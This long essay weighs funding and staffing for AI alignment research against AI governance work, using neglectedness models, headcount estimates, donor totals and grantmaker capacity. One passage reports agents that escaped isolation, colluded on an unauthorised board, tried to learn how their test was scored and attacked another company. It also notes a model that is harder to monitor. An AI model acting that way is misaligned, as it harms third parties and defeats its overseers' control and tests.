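Most of this evidence comes from large, mature fields, whereas alignment and governance research on advanced AI are both young. Cotton-Barratt cites one study of young fields, by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors has a logarithmic relationship to the total number of contributors in mature fields, but a square-root relationship in new ones. Cotton-Barratt isn't sure that counting first-rate contributors is a good measure of progress. If it is, alignment's advantage in the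 worked example would be closer to 1.3 than 2.7, and a modest difference in tractability could reverse it.

### Fixed costs, thresholds and causes that are too neglected

Early effort sometimes achieves less than later effort. Suppose a policy institute must spend $500,000 a year on staff and premises before it can produce anything, and $50,000 on each report after that. With $600,000 it produces two reports at $300,000 each, and with $1.5 million it produces twenty at $75,000 each. If a donor gives the first $500,000 and nobody else contributes, the institute produces no reports.

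Laws have thresholds as well. Take a bill that needs 51 votes in a legislature of 100. If its supporters were certain they had 40, one more would not change the outcome. But their forecasts are uncertain. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five votes. An extra vote decides the outcome only if exactly 50 others vote for the bill. The chance of that is about 1% when the forecast is 40 votes, 8% when it is 50, and 1% again when it is 60. An extra vote therefore becomes roughly seven times as valuable as the forecast rises from 40 to 50, then loses value. The bill's chance of passing follows an S-shaped curve, with increasing returns at first and diminishing returns later. The increase in value per dollar may be less than sevenfold, since the last members to be persuaded are often the most expensive.

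Cotton-Barratt's single problem also has a threshold, but its expected returns diminish from the start because nobody knows the difficulty of an open research problem within a factor of ten. Lobbyists can count votes, but a campaign for a law that no legislator has yet considered is more like the research problem. Thresholds in politics are therefore a good reason to finish a campaign that is close to winning, but a weak reason to expect increasing returns across the rest of governance.

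A cause can also be too neglected for one more person to achieve much. The three-factor formula breaks down when nobody works on a problem, because neglectedness is 1/*R* and *R* is zero. The first person in a new field isn't infinitely effective, and may have no colleagues to check her work, no data and no officials who understand her recommendations. Some easy opportunities can't be found until someone has done the groundwork. Early global health charities could choose cheap, effective treatments only because others had already run the trials.

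In a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe guesses that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than its findings, such as training researchers, widening their network and giving thoughtful people the authority to advise governments. If he is right, early researchers may make later ones more productive, which could offset diminishing returns for a while. He makes a similar claim, less strongly, about AI safety research, so his argument supports working in young fields more than it supports choosing governance over alignment.

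MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, propose a way to handle such cases. They point out that a high 1/*R* intuitively favours more work only if returns diminish. With linear returns, measured tractability rises in step with *R* and exactly cancels the fall in neglectedness. They therefore suggest dividing the marginal return differently:

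progress from the next unit = (whole problem / total work needed to solve it) × leverage

The first factor is the average progress per unit of effort over the whole problem. Leverage is the next unit's progress divided by that average. If a problem takes 10,000 units to solve, the average unit solves 0.01% of it. If the next unit would solve 0.03%, its leverage is 3. With linear returns, leverage is always 1. For a bill far short of a majority, leverage is below 1 no matter how few people are campaigning. According to the EA Forum, this extends the framework to problems with constant or increasing returns.

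The drawback is that the calculation requires the total work needed to solve the problem, which Cotton-Barratt assumed nobody knew. Leverage is easier to use where people know the size of the whole task, as with a vote count, than for alignment, where estimates of the remaining work differ widely.

### When breadth raises the marginal return

The strongest case for giving a broad field more resources is that it has more places where the early, productive work is still undone. Suppose a field has *n* independent parts, each with stakes *s*, and that effort *r* on one part does *s* × ln(1 + *r*) of good. (Adding 1 keeps the first unit's value finite.) If funders spread a total effort *R* evenly, each part gets *R*/*n*, and the total good is

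*n* × *s* × ln(1 + *R*/*n*)

Differentiating with respect to *R* gives the marginal return:

*s* / (1 + *R*/*n*)

At *R* = 9, the next unit is worth 0.1*s* if there is only one part. If there are nine parts, each has received one unit and the next is worth 0.5*s*, five times as much. However many parts there are, the marginal return can't exceed *s*, the value of starting on an untouched part.

This is a valid argument for more resources, and it can apply to the rest of governance. Dafoe describes several ways in which AI could contribute to a catastrophe without any system pursuing the wrong goal. Better sensors could make nuclear deterrence less stable, AI surveillance could entrench authoritarian governments, and competition could push countries and companies to sacrifice privacy or equality for an advantage. If these are separate dangers, each with its own stakes and early opportunities,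 then each adds a useful place to spend money, even if it is less important than the parts already funded. If a part worth *s* already has nine units, the first unit in an untouched part does more good than a tenth unit in the old one as long as the stakes in the untouched part exceed *s*/10.

The benefit disappears if the parts are only a finer division of the same problem. Let the total stakes be fixed at *S*, so that each part has stakes *S*/*n*. The marginal return becomes

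*S* / (*n* + *R*)

At *R* = 9, the marginal return falls from *S*/10 with one part to *S*/18 with nine, because each part carries a ninth of the stakes but is assumed to be as hard to make progress on as the undivided problem. If each part were also nine times as easy, the marginal return would stay at *S*/10. Listing nine offices that must approve a single auditing law lengthens the governance agenda but doesn't make another lobbyist more valuable.

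Even where breadth adds stakes, the advantage of adding effort to the broader field depends on how much effort its parts already have. If the nine parts had 81 units between them, the next unit would be worth 0.1*s*, the same as in a single part with nine units. The broader field should get nine times as much total effort as the single part, and in this case it already would.

### Breadth as insurance against being wrong

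Dafoe argues for breadth because it is uncertain which dangers will prove critical. Suppose that only one of nine parts matters, that each is equally likely to be the one, and that spending *r* units on it does *S* × ln(1 + *r*) of good. A funder with nine units could put them all into one part, for a one-in-nine chance of doing 2.3*S* of good, or 0.26*S* on average. Putting one unit into each part guarantees 0.69*S*, which is 2.7 times as much expected good.

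But uncertainty doesn't make the next unit of effort more valuable. Each part has expected stakes of *S*/9, as in the case of divided stakes, so the marginal return is *S*/18. If the funder knew which part mattered, the marginal return would be *S*/10 even after all nine units had gone to that part. Uncertainty is a reason to spread a given budget, but doesn't on its own justify a larger one. It does make information valuable, since a funder who knew where to spend the nine units would do 2.3*S* of good instead of 0.69*S*. That supports Dafoe's view that breadth makes prioritizing more important.

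How far to spread also depends on how uncertain the funder is. Suppose she has nine units to divide between alignment and the rest of governance, with the same assumptions about returns. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that alignment is the part that matters, she should give it 5.6 units and the rest of governance 3.4. At 90%, she should give alignment 8.9 units and the rest almost nothing. If each part needs five units before it produces anything, she can bring only one to that level, and dividing the units evenly would achieve nothing.

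Dafoe's essay contains another argument for breadth, which doesn't depend on covering every possibility now. He expects any detailed plan for international control of AI to fail if it is written many years ahead. H.G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, but the attempt to put them under international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, technical details and the personalities of the people involved. Dafoe wants experts in many areas who can adapt when the details become clear. Such people are worth more than the even-spread model implies, because they can move to whichever part turns out to matter. But a physicist who advises diplomats on warheads can't quickly become an expert on trade law, so some of the breadth has to exist beforehand.

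### When neglect is a good sign

Funders often treat an area's lack of money or people as evidence that adding more would do a lot of good. That works best if other people allocate their effort more or less at random. If instead every funder shares the same values, knows the same facts and always funds the best remaining opportunity, they will move money around until the next dollar does the same good in every area they fund. An extra dollar will then do no more good in a small funded area than in a large one, and even the first dollar would do less good in the areas that receive nothing.

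In the worked example's best split, alignment had 600 units and the rest of governance had 900, yet the next unit was worth the same in both. Someone who saw only that alignment had fewer people, and assumed the two problems were equally important, would wrongly favor alignment for the next unit.

Real funders are partly informed about where effort is most valuable. Suppose two areas look equally important and tractable, but one has 100 units of effort and the other 400. With logarithmic returns, the next unit seems four times as valuable in the smaller area. If the difference is equally likely to be an accident or the result of well-informed funders equalising the returns, the expected advantage falls to 2.5 times. The three-factor formula still holds, but an analyst who uses the fourfold figure has overestimated the smaller area's importance or tractability by ignoring what other people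 know.

It therefore helps to ask *why* an area is neglected. A company has little reason to pay for work that mostly benefits its competitors' customers, and a government may care less about foreigners or people not yet born. A funder who does care about these people can treat the resulting gap as a promising sign. The same is true if Casper is right that alignment attracts researchers partly because its puzzles are more fun, since governance would then be short of people for a reason unrelated to its value. But if experienced grantmakers with similar aims have studied a policy area and declined to fund it, a newcomer should find out why before treating the gap as promising.

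## How much effort each field receives and what it has achieved

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time-equivalent workers and non-technical AI safety (policy, governance and advocacy) had about 500. His figures for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn staff and publications. He called the figure he recorded for each "an intuitive guess". His categories also differ a little from the fields compared here, since his technical list includes some work on AI security and forecasting that isn't alignment research.

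McAleese fitted curves to the years from 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 21% a year in technical staff and about 30% in non-technical staff. But the rise in technical staff from 300 to 600 in three years requires growth of 26% a year, and the rise in non-technical staff from 100 to 500 requires 71%. His curves are flatter because he assumed that every organisation had had its present number of staff since it was founded. The model therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year since 2010. One commenter remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI in 2015, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that the model was too high for that year.

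The 71% is probably too high. About 290 of the non-technical staff in his 2025 tables work at organisations that already existed in 2022. Either those organisations roughly tripled in size or, more likely, the figure of 100 left a lot of people out.

### The missing company staff

Most doubts in the comments were about AI companies. McAleese lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One commenter was surprised that the Anthropic and DeepMind figures were so low, and another thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese answered that he counted teams working full time on safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and that he might have missed many people who do such work some of the time.

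Another commenter noticed that his estimates for past years had all gone up since 2022, and guessed that the present total might likewise be 50 to 100% too low. The revisions are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because part of the increase comes from assuming constant staff, which inflates the estimates for early years but doesn't affect the one for 2025.

A newer count of company staff is much higher. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 column in Mint by a Bloomberg writer, reported that the business intelligence firm Glass.ai had found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles, and used a broad definition of safety staff that included people working on security or on chatbots'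 effects on users' mental health, temporary fellows, and people who report bugs for rewards. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind said the estimates were too low but gave no figures of their own.

Much of the gap between 85 and 373 comes from different definitions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and that only about 16 were left. McAleese's 15 is close to that. Including the people who keep ChatGPT from harming its users gives a far larger number, but their work may do little to help control systems smarter than humans.

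Headcounts understate the importance of company staff. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for their safety and reliability research than any of the major US universities it tracked. The paper calls this research "AI governance research", although the work is technical. Headcounts also leave out research done by AI systems, such as Anthropic's automated alignment researchers.

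The non-technical count has errors in both directions. McAleese lists the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 people, but a commenter who works there guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of transformative AI. Another commenter pointed to a very large social science literature on AI policy whose writers mostly don't appear in the tables.

### How much better the alignment work has to be

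With logarithmic returns, the value of the next person is scale times tractability divided by the number of people already there. Using 600 and 500, a new person does more good in technical work only if

(scale × tractability of technical work) / (scale × tractability of the rest) > 600/500 = 1.2

With about 600 people in technical alignment and 500 in governance, the break-even ratio is 1.2, meaning that the next person is worth the same in either field if alignment carries 1.2 times the stakes and is equally tractable. If the true technical headcount is twice McAleese's figure of 600, the ratio is 2.4. Replacing the 85 company staff in his tables with Glass.ai's count of 373 gives about 890 technical people and a ratio of 1.8.

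| Who is counted | Technical | Rest of governance | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's figures for 2022 | 300 | 100 | 3.0 |
| His figures for 2025 | 600 | 500 | 1.2 |
| 2025, with Glass.ai's company staff | 890 | 500 | 1.8 |
| 2025, with twice the technical staff | 1,200 | 500 | 2.4 |
| 2025, with evaluators moved to governance | 500 | 600 | 0.8 |

On the 2022 figures, the same percentage increase in effort had to do three times as much good in alignment as in governance to justify adding the next person to alignment. If both sets of figures were right, governance would have lost most of its advantage in neglectedness in three years. But the 2022 governance figure is probably too low, so some of that advantage may never have existed.

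The last row covers about 100 people at METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, who test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. McAleese classes them as technical safety, and Ji and colleagues would count much of their work as alignment. But regulators can't enforce a safety standard without tests, so the work could also be classed as governance. Moving these people to governance takes the ratio below 1. That isn't really a reason to favour alignment, because the good their work could do must then be counted under governance too.

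Even the largest of these ratios would be close to a tie on 80,000 Hours' scoring system. If a reader considers the fields equally tractable and thinks misaligned AI accounts for nine-tenths of the danger, or for a tenth, she will get the same answer whichever row she uses. The headcounts matter for people whose estimates of scale and tractability, taken together, barely favor either field.

### What the money adds

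Funding is growing much faster than staff. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders who together gave about $570 million in 2025 and are expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are slightly too high because some of the funders give to one another. If returns to yearly spending are logarithmic and nothing else changes, tripling the spending cuts the value of the next dollar to a third. However, much else has changed, including the models' abilities.

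Neither source splits the money between technical work and the rest of governance, but some of the funders favour one over the other. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, expects to donate up to $100 million in 2026, and governance is the only AI programme it names. The Astralis Foundation, which plans to reach about the same amount, supports international cooperation and governance capacity as well as safety work in Asia and Europe. Comparing their combined $200 million with Coefficient's $1 billion would give a break-even ratio of 5 for dollars, far above the 1.2 for people.

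That figure is too crude to use. Coefficient's sum includes fieldbuilding, which trains policy staff as well as researchers, and omits some of its policy grants. Macroscopic also gives to causes outside AI. But governance plausibly has less money per person than alignment, because technical salaries are high and experiments need computers. Manifund mentions a Coefficient grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical group that McAleese had listed with ten people.

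### Work that would happen anyway

The formula treats a newcomer as adding one unit of effort. Some people in AI safety think she may add much less if she does work that AI companies already want done.

They argue that a company gains commercially from some safety research, because a model that lies to customers or deletes their files loses business and invites lawsuits. The company will therefore pay for this research until another dollar spent on safety brings in no more than another dollar spent on making models more capable. If a charity then pays for the same research, the company needs to do less of it and can spend the savings on capabilities. The charity has added very little safety and may have slightly sped up the AI race. The same applies to someone who takes a job at the company that another qualified person would have filled.

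If half of a new alignment researcher's work replaces work that a company would otherwise have paid for, she adds only half a unit of effort, and the break-even ratio doubles from 1.2 to 2.4. If there are also twice as many technical staff as McAleese thinks, the ratio doubles again to 4.8.

The count of existing effort should include company staff, whatever the motive for their work and even if they would be there anyway. They have already done the easy experiments, so a newcomer has to start from what remains.

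There is some evidence that companies do more safety work as they need it. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* examines the companies' publications and finds OpenAI improving, which its author calls "expected, rational behavior as their models become more powerful". The differences between companies are uncertain, since the confidence intervals overlap or nearly do. A rising share of safety papers could also mean that researchers who cared about safety had pushed their employers to do more of it.

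Proponents accept several limits to the argument. Someone who cares about preventing a catastrophe may do a commercially useful job better than the person who would otherwise have it, especially if that person would be content to train a model that merely looks safe. Some companies may also spend more on safety than is good for business. And the argument barely applies to research that no company has a commercial reason to fund, such as long-shot attempts to align systems far beyond today's. It is therefore better as advice about which alignment work to fund than as a case against the field.

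A bolder version of this argument is that preventing small accidents can be counterproductive, because accidents frighten companies and governments into doing more about safety. An outsider who made accidents rarer would also reduce that pressure. Political advocacy would become more valuable, since advocates could use the alarm after an accident to get laws passed. This version seems much more speculative. A small accident can do real harm, and a frightened government may pass a useless law or none at all. The argument also depends on accidents staying small long enough for people to learn from them.

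Governance work can also be replaced or cancelled out. If funders spend more on advocacy, companies may spend more on lobbying. Supporters of advocacy reply that this at least costs the companies money, that the public distrusts the companies, and that extra lobbying also has diminishing returns. If opponents cancelled out half of each new advocate's effect, and companies would have done half of each new alignment researcher's work anyway, the break-even ratio would return to 1.2.

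### Opponents and officials

The 500 people McAleese counts are a small part of the political effort. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* (2026) reports that AI-related super PACs had put $25 million into races for the US Congress. A super PAC is a campaign group that can spend unlimited sums on an election but can't coordinate with the candidates. One of these groups, Leading the Future, opposes stricter regulation and had spent millions against Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. According to a commenter on the article, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had pledged $50 million to Leading the Future.

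The industry is divided. Anthropic (2026) has given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, on condition that none of it is used to influence elections. That is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the older AI safety funders, gave to all its grantees in 2025. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic's employees had also given over $880,000 directly to political campaigns, including $186,000 to Bores. OpenAI's employees had given over $300,000, and many of the largest donors among them appear to work on safety.

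Opposing money doesn't simply subtract from the advocates' own. In a common model of political contests, a side that spends *A* against opponents who spend *L* wins with probability *A*/(*A* + *L*), and its next dollar raises that probability by

*L* / (*A* + *L*)²

If advocates have $40 million and the industry has $50 million, another million raises the advocates' chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points. It adds only 0.2 points if the industry has $400 million, because the advocates will probably lose anyway, or if it has $5 million, because they will probably win anyway. So heavy lobbying by the industry can be a reason to give more or a reason to give up, depending on how badly outmatched the advocates are.

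At least 85 of the 500 non-technical people are government staff at the European AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute or its American counterpart, and 50 of the technical people work for the UK institute. Excluding all of them raises the break-even ratio only from 1.2 to 1.3. But McAleese doesn't count legislators and their aides, who do some of the most important work. Bores, for example, wrote most of New York's law himself.

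### What governance work has to show

The achievements of AI governance work include two state laws. California passed SB 53 in 2025, after a campaign led by the state senator Scott Wiener. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores wrote, imposes similar duties from January 2027. Transformer describes the two laws as models for bills in several other states. Advocates also helped defeat a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

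Most of these victories came after setbacks or concessions. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. California's governor vetoed it in 2024, and SB 53 has neither requirement. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only after changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first offence from $10 million to $1 million. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but had also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

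A small group can help pass a law. Encode AI, which McAleese lists with seven people, was one of three outside sponsors of California's SB 53. Wiener had also spent years on the subject, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. Crediting the law to Encode alone would therefore overstate how tractable governance is. Nobody knows how much later, or in what form, California would have acted without Encode.

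The argument about work that would happen anyway also applies here. Several leading companies had already published safety plans of the kind that SB 53 requires, so for them the law mostly makes it harder to stop. This helps when competition gives a company reasons to drop its promises, but it is worth less than making a company do something new. Anthropic, which supported the state transparency laws, now says that transparency alone is not enough. It wants governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims, fine those that break the rules and, ultimately, slow or block the release of a dangerous model. SB 53 gives California no power to block a release. If most of the value lies in that power, the laws so far have solved only a small share of the problem.

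Unexpected events can change how tractable governance is. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention to AI risk surged after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. Attention rose further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. A policy team that had seemed to achieve nothing in 2025 might have found legislators eager for its draft a year later. Such shifts make past results a poor guide to what more funding would achieve, but they give some support to Dafoe's case for training experts before they are needed.

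### What technical work has to show

Alignment research has changed how companies train almost every chatbot. The best-known result is from 2022, when Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on people's judgements of their answers. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion but hadn't had this training. Few results in either field are as clear. But the method also made the models far more useful, so companies had a strong incentive to develop it anyway. And because it rewards answers that people like, it offers only a weak guarantee when a system can deceive the people who judge it.

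The failures of 2026 came from much stronger models. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Like the CoinRun agent, they competently pursued something their developers hadn't intended, but this time they harmed another company.

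The incident counts against more than alignment research. Better training might have kept the agents from trying to attack, but better isolation would have made the attack impossible, and a company under less competitive pressure might have isolated them more carefully. Researchers interviewed by Huo (2026) in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* blamed the companies for focusing on the capabilities race while safety fell behind. If they are right, safety is lacking partly because companies failed to pay for and apply known precautions, which is a governance problem.

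Progress is also hard to judge when the task keeps getting harder. Hiscott and Hendrycks report concerns that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is more difficult to monitor for misaligned behaviour than earlier models. Monitoring methods could have improved a good deal over the year and still fallen behind the models. Monitoring would then appear to be getting worse, though it might have worsened faster without the research.

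McAleese is fairly hopeful about technical alignment. He cites figures from ChatGPT that put the Human Genome Project at about 3,000 researchers and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine effort at about 2,000, and takes them as a sign that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. The figures suggest that alignment could succeed despite the field's small size, but they come mostly from projects that worked, so they can't show how often such projects fail.

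We can't measure the return per person from either field's record, because we don't know what California would have done without the campaigners or how the 2026 models would have behaved without the last hundred alignment researchers. We also have no agreed unit of progress for comparing a law with a training method. At most, the records show that work in both fields can make some progress, and that both have done better on the parts that companies could accept.

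### A group that changed sides

The choices informed people have made between the two fields offer some further evidence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had worked on alignment for longer than almost anyone, announced in January 2024 that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research. It had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. McAleese's tables list MIRI's ten-person technical team as closing in 2024 and a five-person advocacy team as opening that year.

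MIRI's shift from technical research to policy is unusually informative because MIRI was trying to prevent the same catastrophe before and after it. The scale of the problem hardly changed, so the decision must reflect a judgement about tractability or neglectedness. Neglectedness was a reason to stay. MIRI specialised in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, and the other active groups that McAleese places in that field have eight people in total. MIRI must therefore have thought its own research much less tractable than policy, even though it wasn't optimistic about getting an international halt.

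It is less clear how far that judgement extends to other alignment research. McAleese's tables list 15 new groups that started technical work in the year MIRI changed course. Thirteen of them went into interpretability, AI security or the safety of language models, none of which had ever been MIRI's speciality. Their founders may have been more optimistic than MIRI about alignment in general, or they may have agreed with MIRI about agent foundations but seen better prospects in other areas.

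## How much new money and how many new people each field can use

Absorptive capacity is how much new money, or how many new people, a field can turn into useful work in a given period. A funder may conclude that her next dollar would do more good in one field, then find that the field can't use it this year. Absorptive capacity depends on how many supervisors, organisations and computers the field has now, so investment can raise it. It differs from diminishing returns, which would occur even if a field had decades to adjust.

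Suppose a research field has 100 mentors, and each can supervise three new researchers who cost $200,000 a year apiece. The field can then absorb 300 researchers and $60 million a year. If donors offer $90 million, the last $30 million buys little that year. It might pay for researchers whom nobody has time to supervise, or raise everyone's salary. This limit would be the same even if the problem were a hundred times as important, because the field would still have only 100 mentors.

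If the number of mentors grows by 20% a year, the limit rises to $72 million next year and about $149 million in five years. It takes nearly 13 years to reach ten times its original level. Donors can speed this up by paying to train mentors, but existing mentors have to do the training. If 20 of the 300 places go to future mentors, who do little research that year, the field loses 20 researcher-years now and gains 60 places a year afterwards.

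A full field can temporarily reverse the ranking from the three-factor formula. In the earlier worked example, the next unit of effort did more good in alignment. If alignment had no places left this year, that unit should go to the rest of governance or to training alignment mentors until places opened up. Likewise, if governance could not use more money this year, new money should go elsewhere for now, even if governance is the larger problem.

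### What holds each field back

Money relieves some shortages much faster than others. A technical group can rent more computing power almost immediately. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for larger compute budgets, and for higher salaries to compete for talent. Its grant to Redwood Research works out to about $3.5 million a year for each of the ten people McAleese listed there, so much of it is presumably for new staff and computers. It has also approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

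Adding mentors takes time, but a field can expand its training a great deal from a small base. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, had five fellows in its first cohort and now takes about 100 at a time, according to Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger. MATS accepts only 4 to 7% of applicants, which could mean that many capable people are waiting for a place, or just that many people apply.

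Access to the most advanced models is even harder to buy. Researchers can download an open model and retrain it, but a donor can't pay for them to study an unfinished frontier model unless the company building it agrees.

The rest of governance also has shortages that are slow to fix. People who know how a bill gets through a committee usually learned it by working in a legislature for years. A donor can't create a post at a regulator, because lawmakers set the regulator's budget and pay scales. Donors can pay for fellowships that place technical people in legislators' offices, but each office has to be willing to take a fellow.

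New money can even reduce an organization's credibility. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) reports that METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives and has turned down donations to stay impartial. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. The people with the most new money to give may therefore be the wrong ones to fund checks on AI companies.

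The law limits political spending too. An American charity can do only a limited amount of lobbying and can't campaign for candidates at all. Private foundations face tighter limits on lobbying. Social welfare organisations, another kind of nonprofit, can lobby freely, but their donors get no tax deduction. One person can give a congressional candidate at most $7,000 across a primary and general election in 2026. Donors who want to spend more have to give to groups such as super PACs.

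### The argument over AI wealth

These limits became more pressing in 2026 as people in AI safety began to expect very large donations. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Transformer valued the pledge at $37.8 billion in March. By the time Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, a stake estimated earlier in the year at roughly $180 billion to $220 billion.

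Much of this money will go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare, and donors may not fulfill their pledges. If the Anthropic founders gave away $112 billion evenly over ten years and a tenth of it went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.1 billion a year from them, compared with the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects 13 funders to give in 2026. If half went to AI safety, the field would receive $5.6 billion a year, three times the 2026 total. The increase could therefore be large but manageable, or far beyond anything the field has handled.

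Some argue that research can't absorb billions of dollars because only a few thousand people work on AI risk, but that media and political campaigns can. Studios, advertising agencies and campaign consultants already know how to spend on that scale. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign cost $1.1 billion, and a major film can cost $200 million or $300 million to make and market. Supporters of this view add that the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the campaigning arm of one prominent safety group spent $310,000. They also cite a Yale poll from spring 2026, in which AI ranked near the bottom of 30 issues voters cared about, as evidence that few of the people who say they want AI regulation vote on it.

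Advertising and film can take the money, but absorptive capacity means the capacity to turn money into *useful* work, and $10 million can be spent on advertising whether or not it changes anyone's vote. A 2026 documentary about AI risk with an Oscar-winning director took only about $713,000 at the American box office. Supporters blame its distribution and point to *The Social Dilemma*, a film about social media that they say reached 100 million households on Netflix. They may be right, but one hit doesn't show what another $100 million spent on films would achieve.

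Returns to political spending can also fall steeply. In the lobbying example from the last section, advocates with $40 million raised their chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points if they spent another million. If they had $1 billion and the industry still had $50 million, another million would add less than 0.005 points. If the industry also had $1 billion, another million would add 0.025 points.

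Some of the expected money can't go to politics. Anthropic has said it will put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion at the listing price, into a public benefit fund. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the company will use none of that equity for lobbying or political giving. Employees who have put shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money for later charitable giving, can't direct that money to candidates either.

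Transformer also expects AI company staff to favour groups that make their industry look responsible over groups that want to stop it, such as MIRI. If that happens, the campaigns most hostile to the companies could stay short of money while the field as a whole has plenty. A donor without ties to the industry might then do more good by supporting those campaigns, if she agrees with their aims and they have the staff to use the money.

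### Whether grantmakers are the constraint

The rival explanation is that good projects exist, or could soon exist, but too few people are available to find and judge them. A former Coefficient grantmaker guessed in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full time. He described this as a low-confidence estimate that took him 20 minutes.

Three grantmakers at Coefficient Giving moved roughly $140 million to technical AI safety research in 2025. Coefficient's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, a job notice from late 2025, says that the technical team had only three grantmakers, made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to make more than $130 million in 2025. Jake Mendel, a member of the team, put the 2025 figure at over $140 million in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*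 (2025). Both 2025 figures were forecasts, but MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* later gave a total of more than $150 million.

The team had three grantmakers in November, but Mendel wrote that it had tripled in a year, so fewer than three people did the work for much of 2025. Grants also needed approval from other staff. Dividing $140 million by three gives about $47 million each. This is well above the usual load at Coefficient Giving, which says in another recruitment notice that its grantmakers working on catastrophic risks are each responsible for an average of $10 million or more a year. Moving another billion dollars would take about 21 people at the technical team's rate and up to 100 at $10 million each.

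Mendel's best evidence that more grantmakers would help is that staff and grants both roughly tripled while the good done per dollar seemed to stay about the same. If he is right, technical research could have used much more than $40 million, and the funder had too few staff to grant more. But the team was judging its own grants, in a post meant to attract applicants, and nobody can yet measure how much good most of those grants did.

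*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, another Coefficient recruitment post, goes further, saying that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. It adds that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the money usually sits in an account for another year.

Scott Alexander, a writer who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. He named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million at once. The fund's temporary evaluators work for a month or two and then move millions of dollars to groups like these. Alexander argued that Coefficient should be able to do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't.

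A Coefficient manager replied that a good organisation can still have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want other donors so that it doesn't depend on Coefficient. It may have uses for more money that would do some good, but less than Coefficient could do with that money elsewhere. Coefficient may have funded it recently and lack the time to check every new claim that it could use more. Or Coefficient may not have reached its application yet.

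Of these reasons, only the lack of time to check claims and applications supports the view that a shortage of grantmakers is the constraint. An organisation whose next project falls below Coefficient's standard has hit diminishing returns, and hiring another grantmaker won't improve the project. It's unclear from the reply how common each reason is, and so how much of the gap more staff would close. The reply does explain why Coefficient wants people who can do more than choose among applications. Much of the work it has in mind is identifying a needed organisation that doesn't exist yet and persuading someone to found it, which takes far more time per dollar than answering applications.

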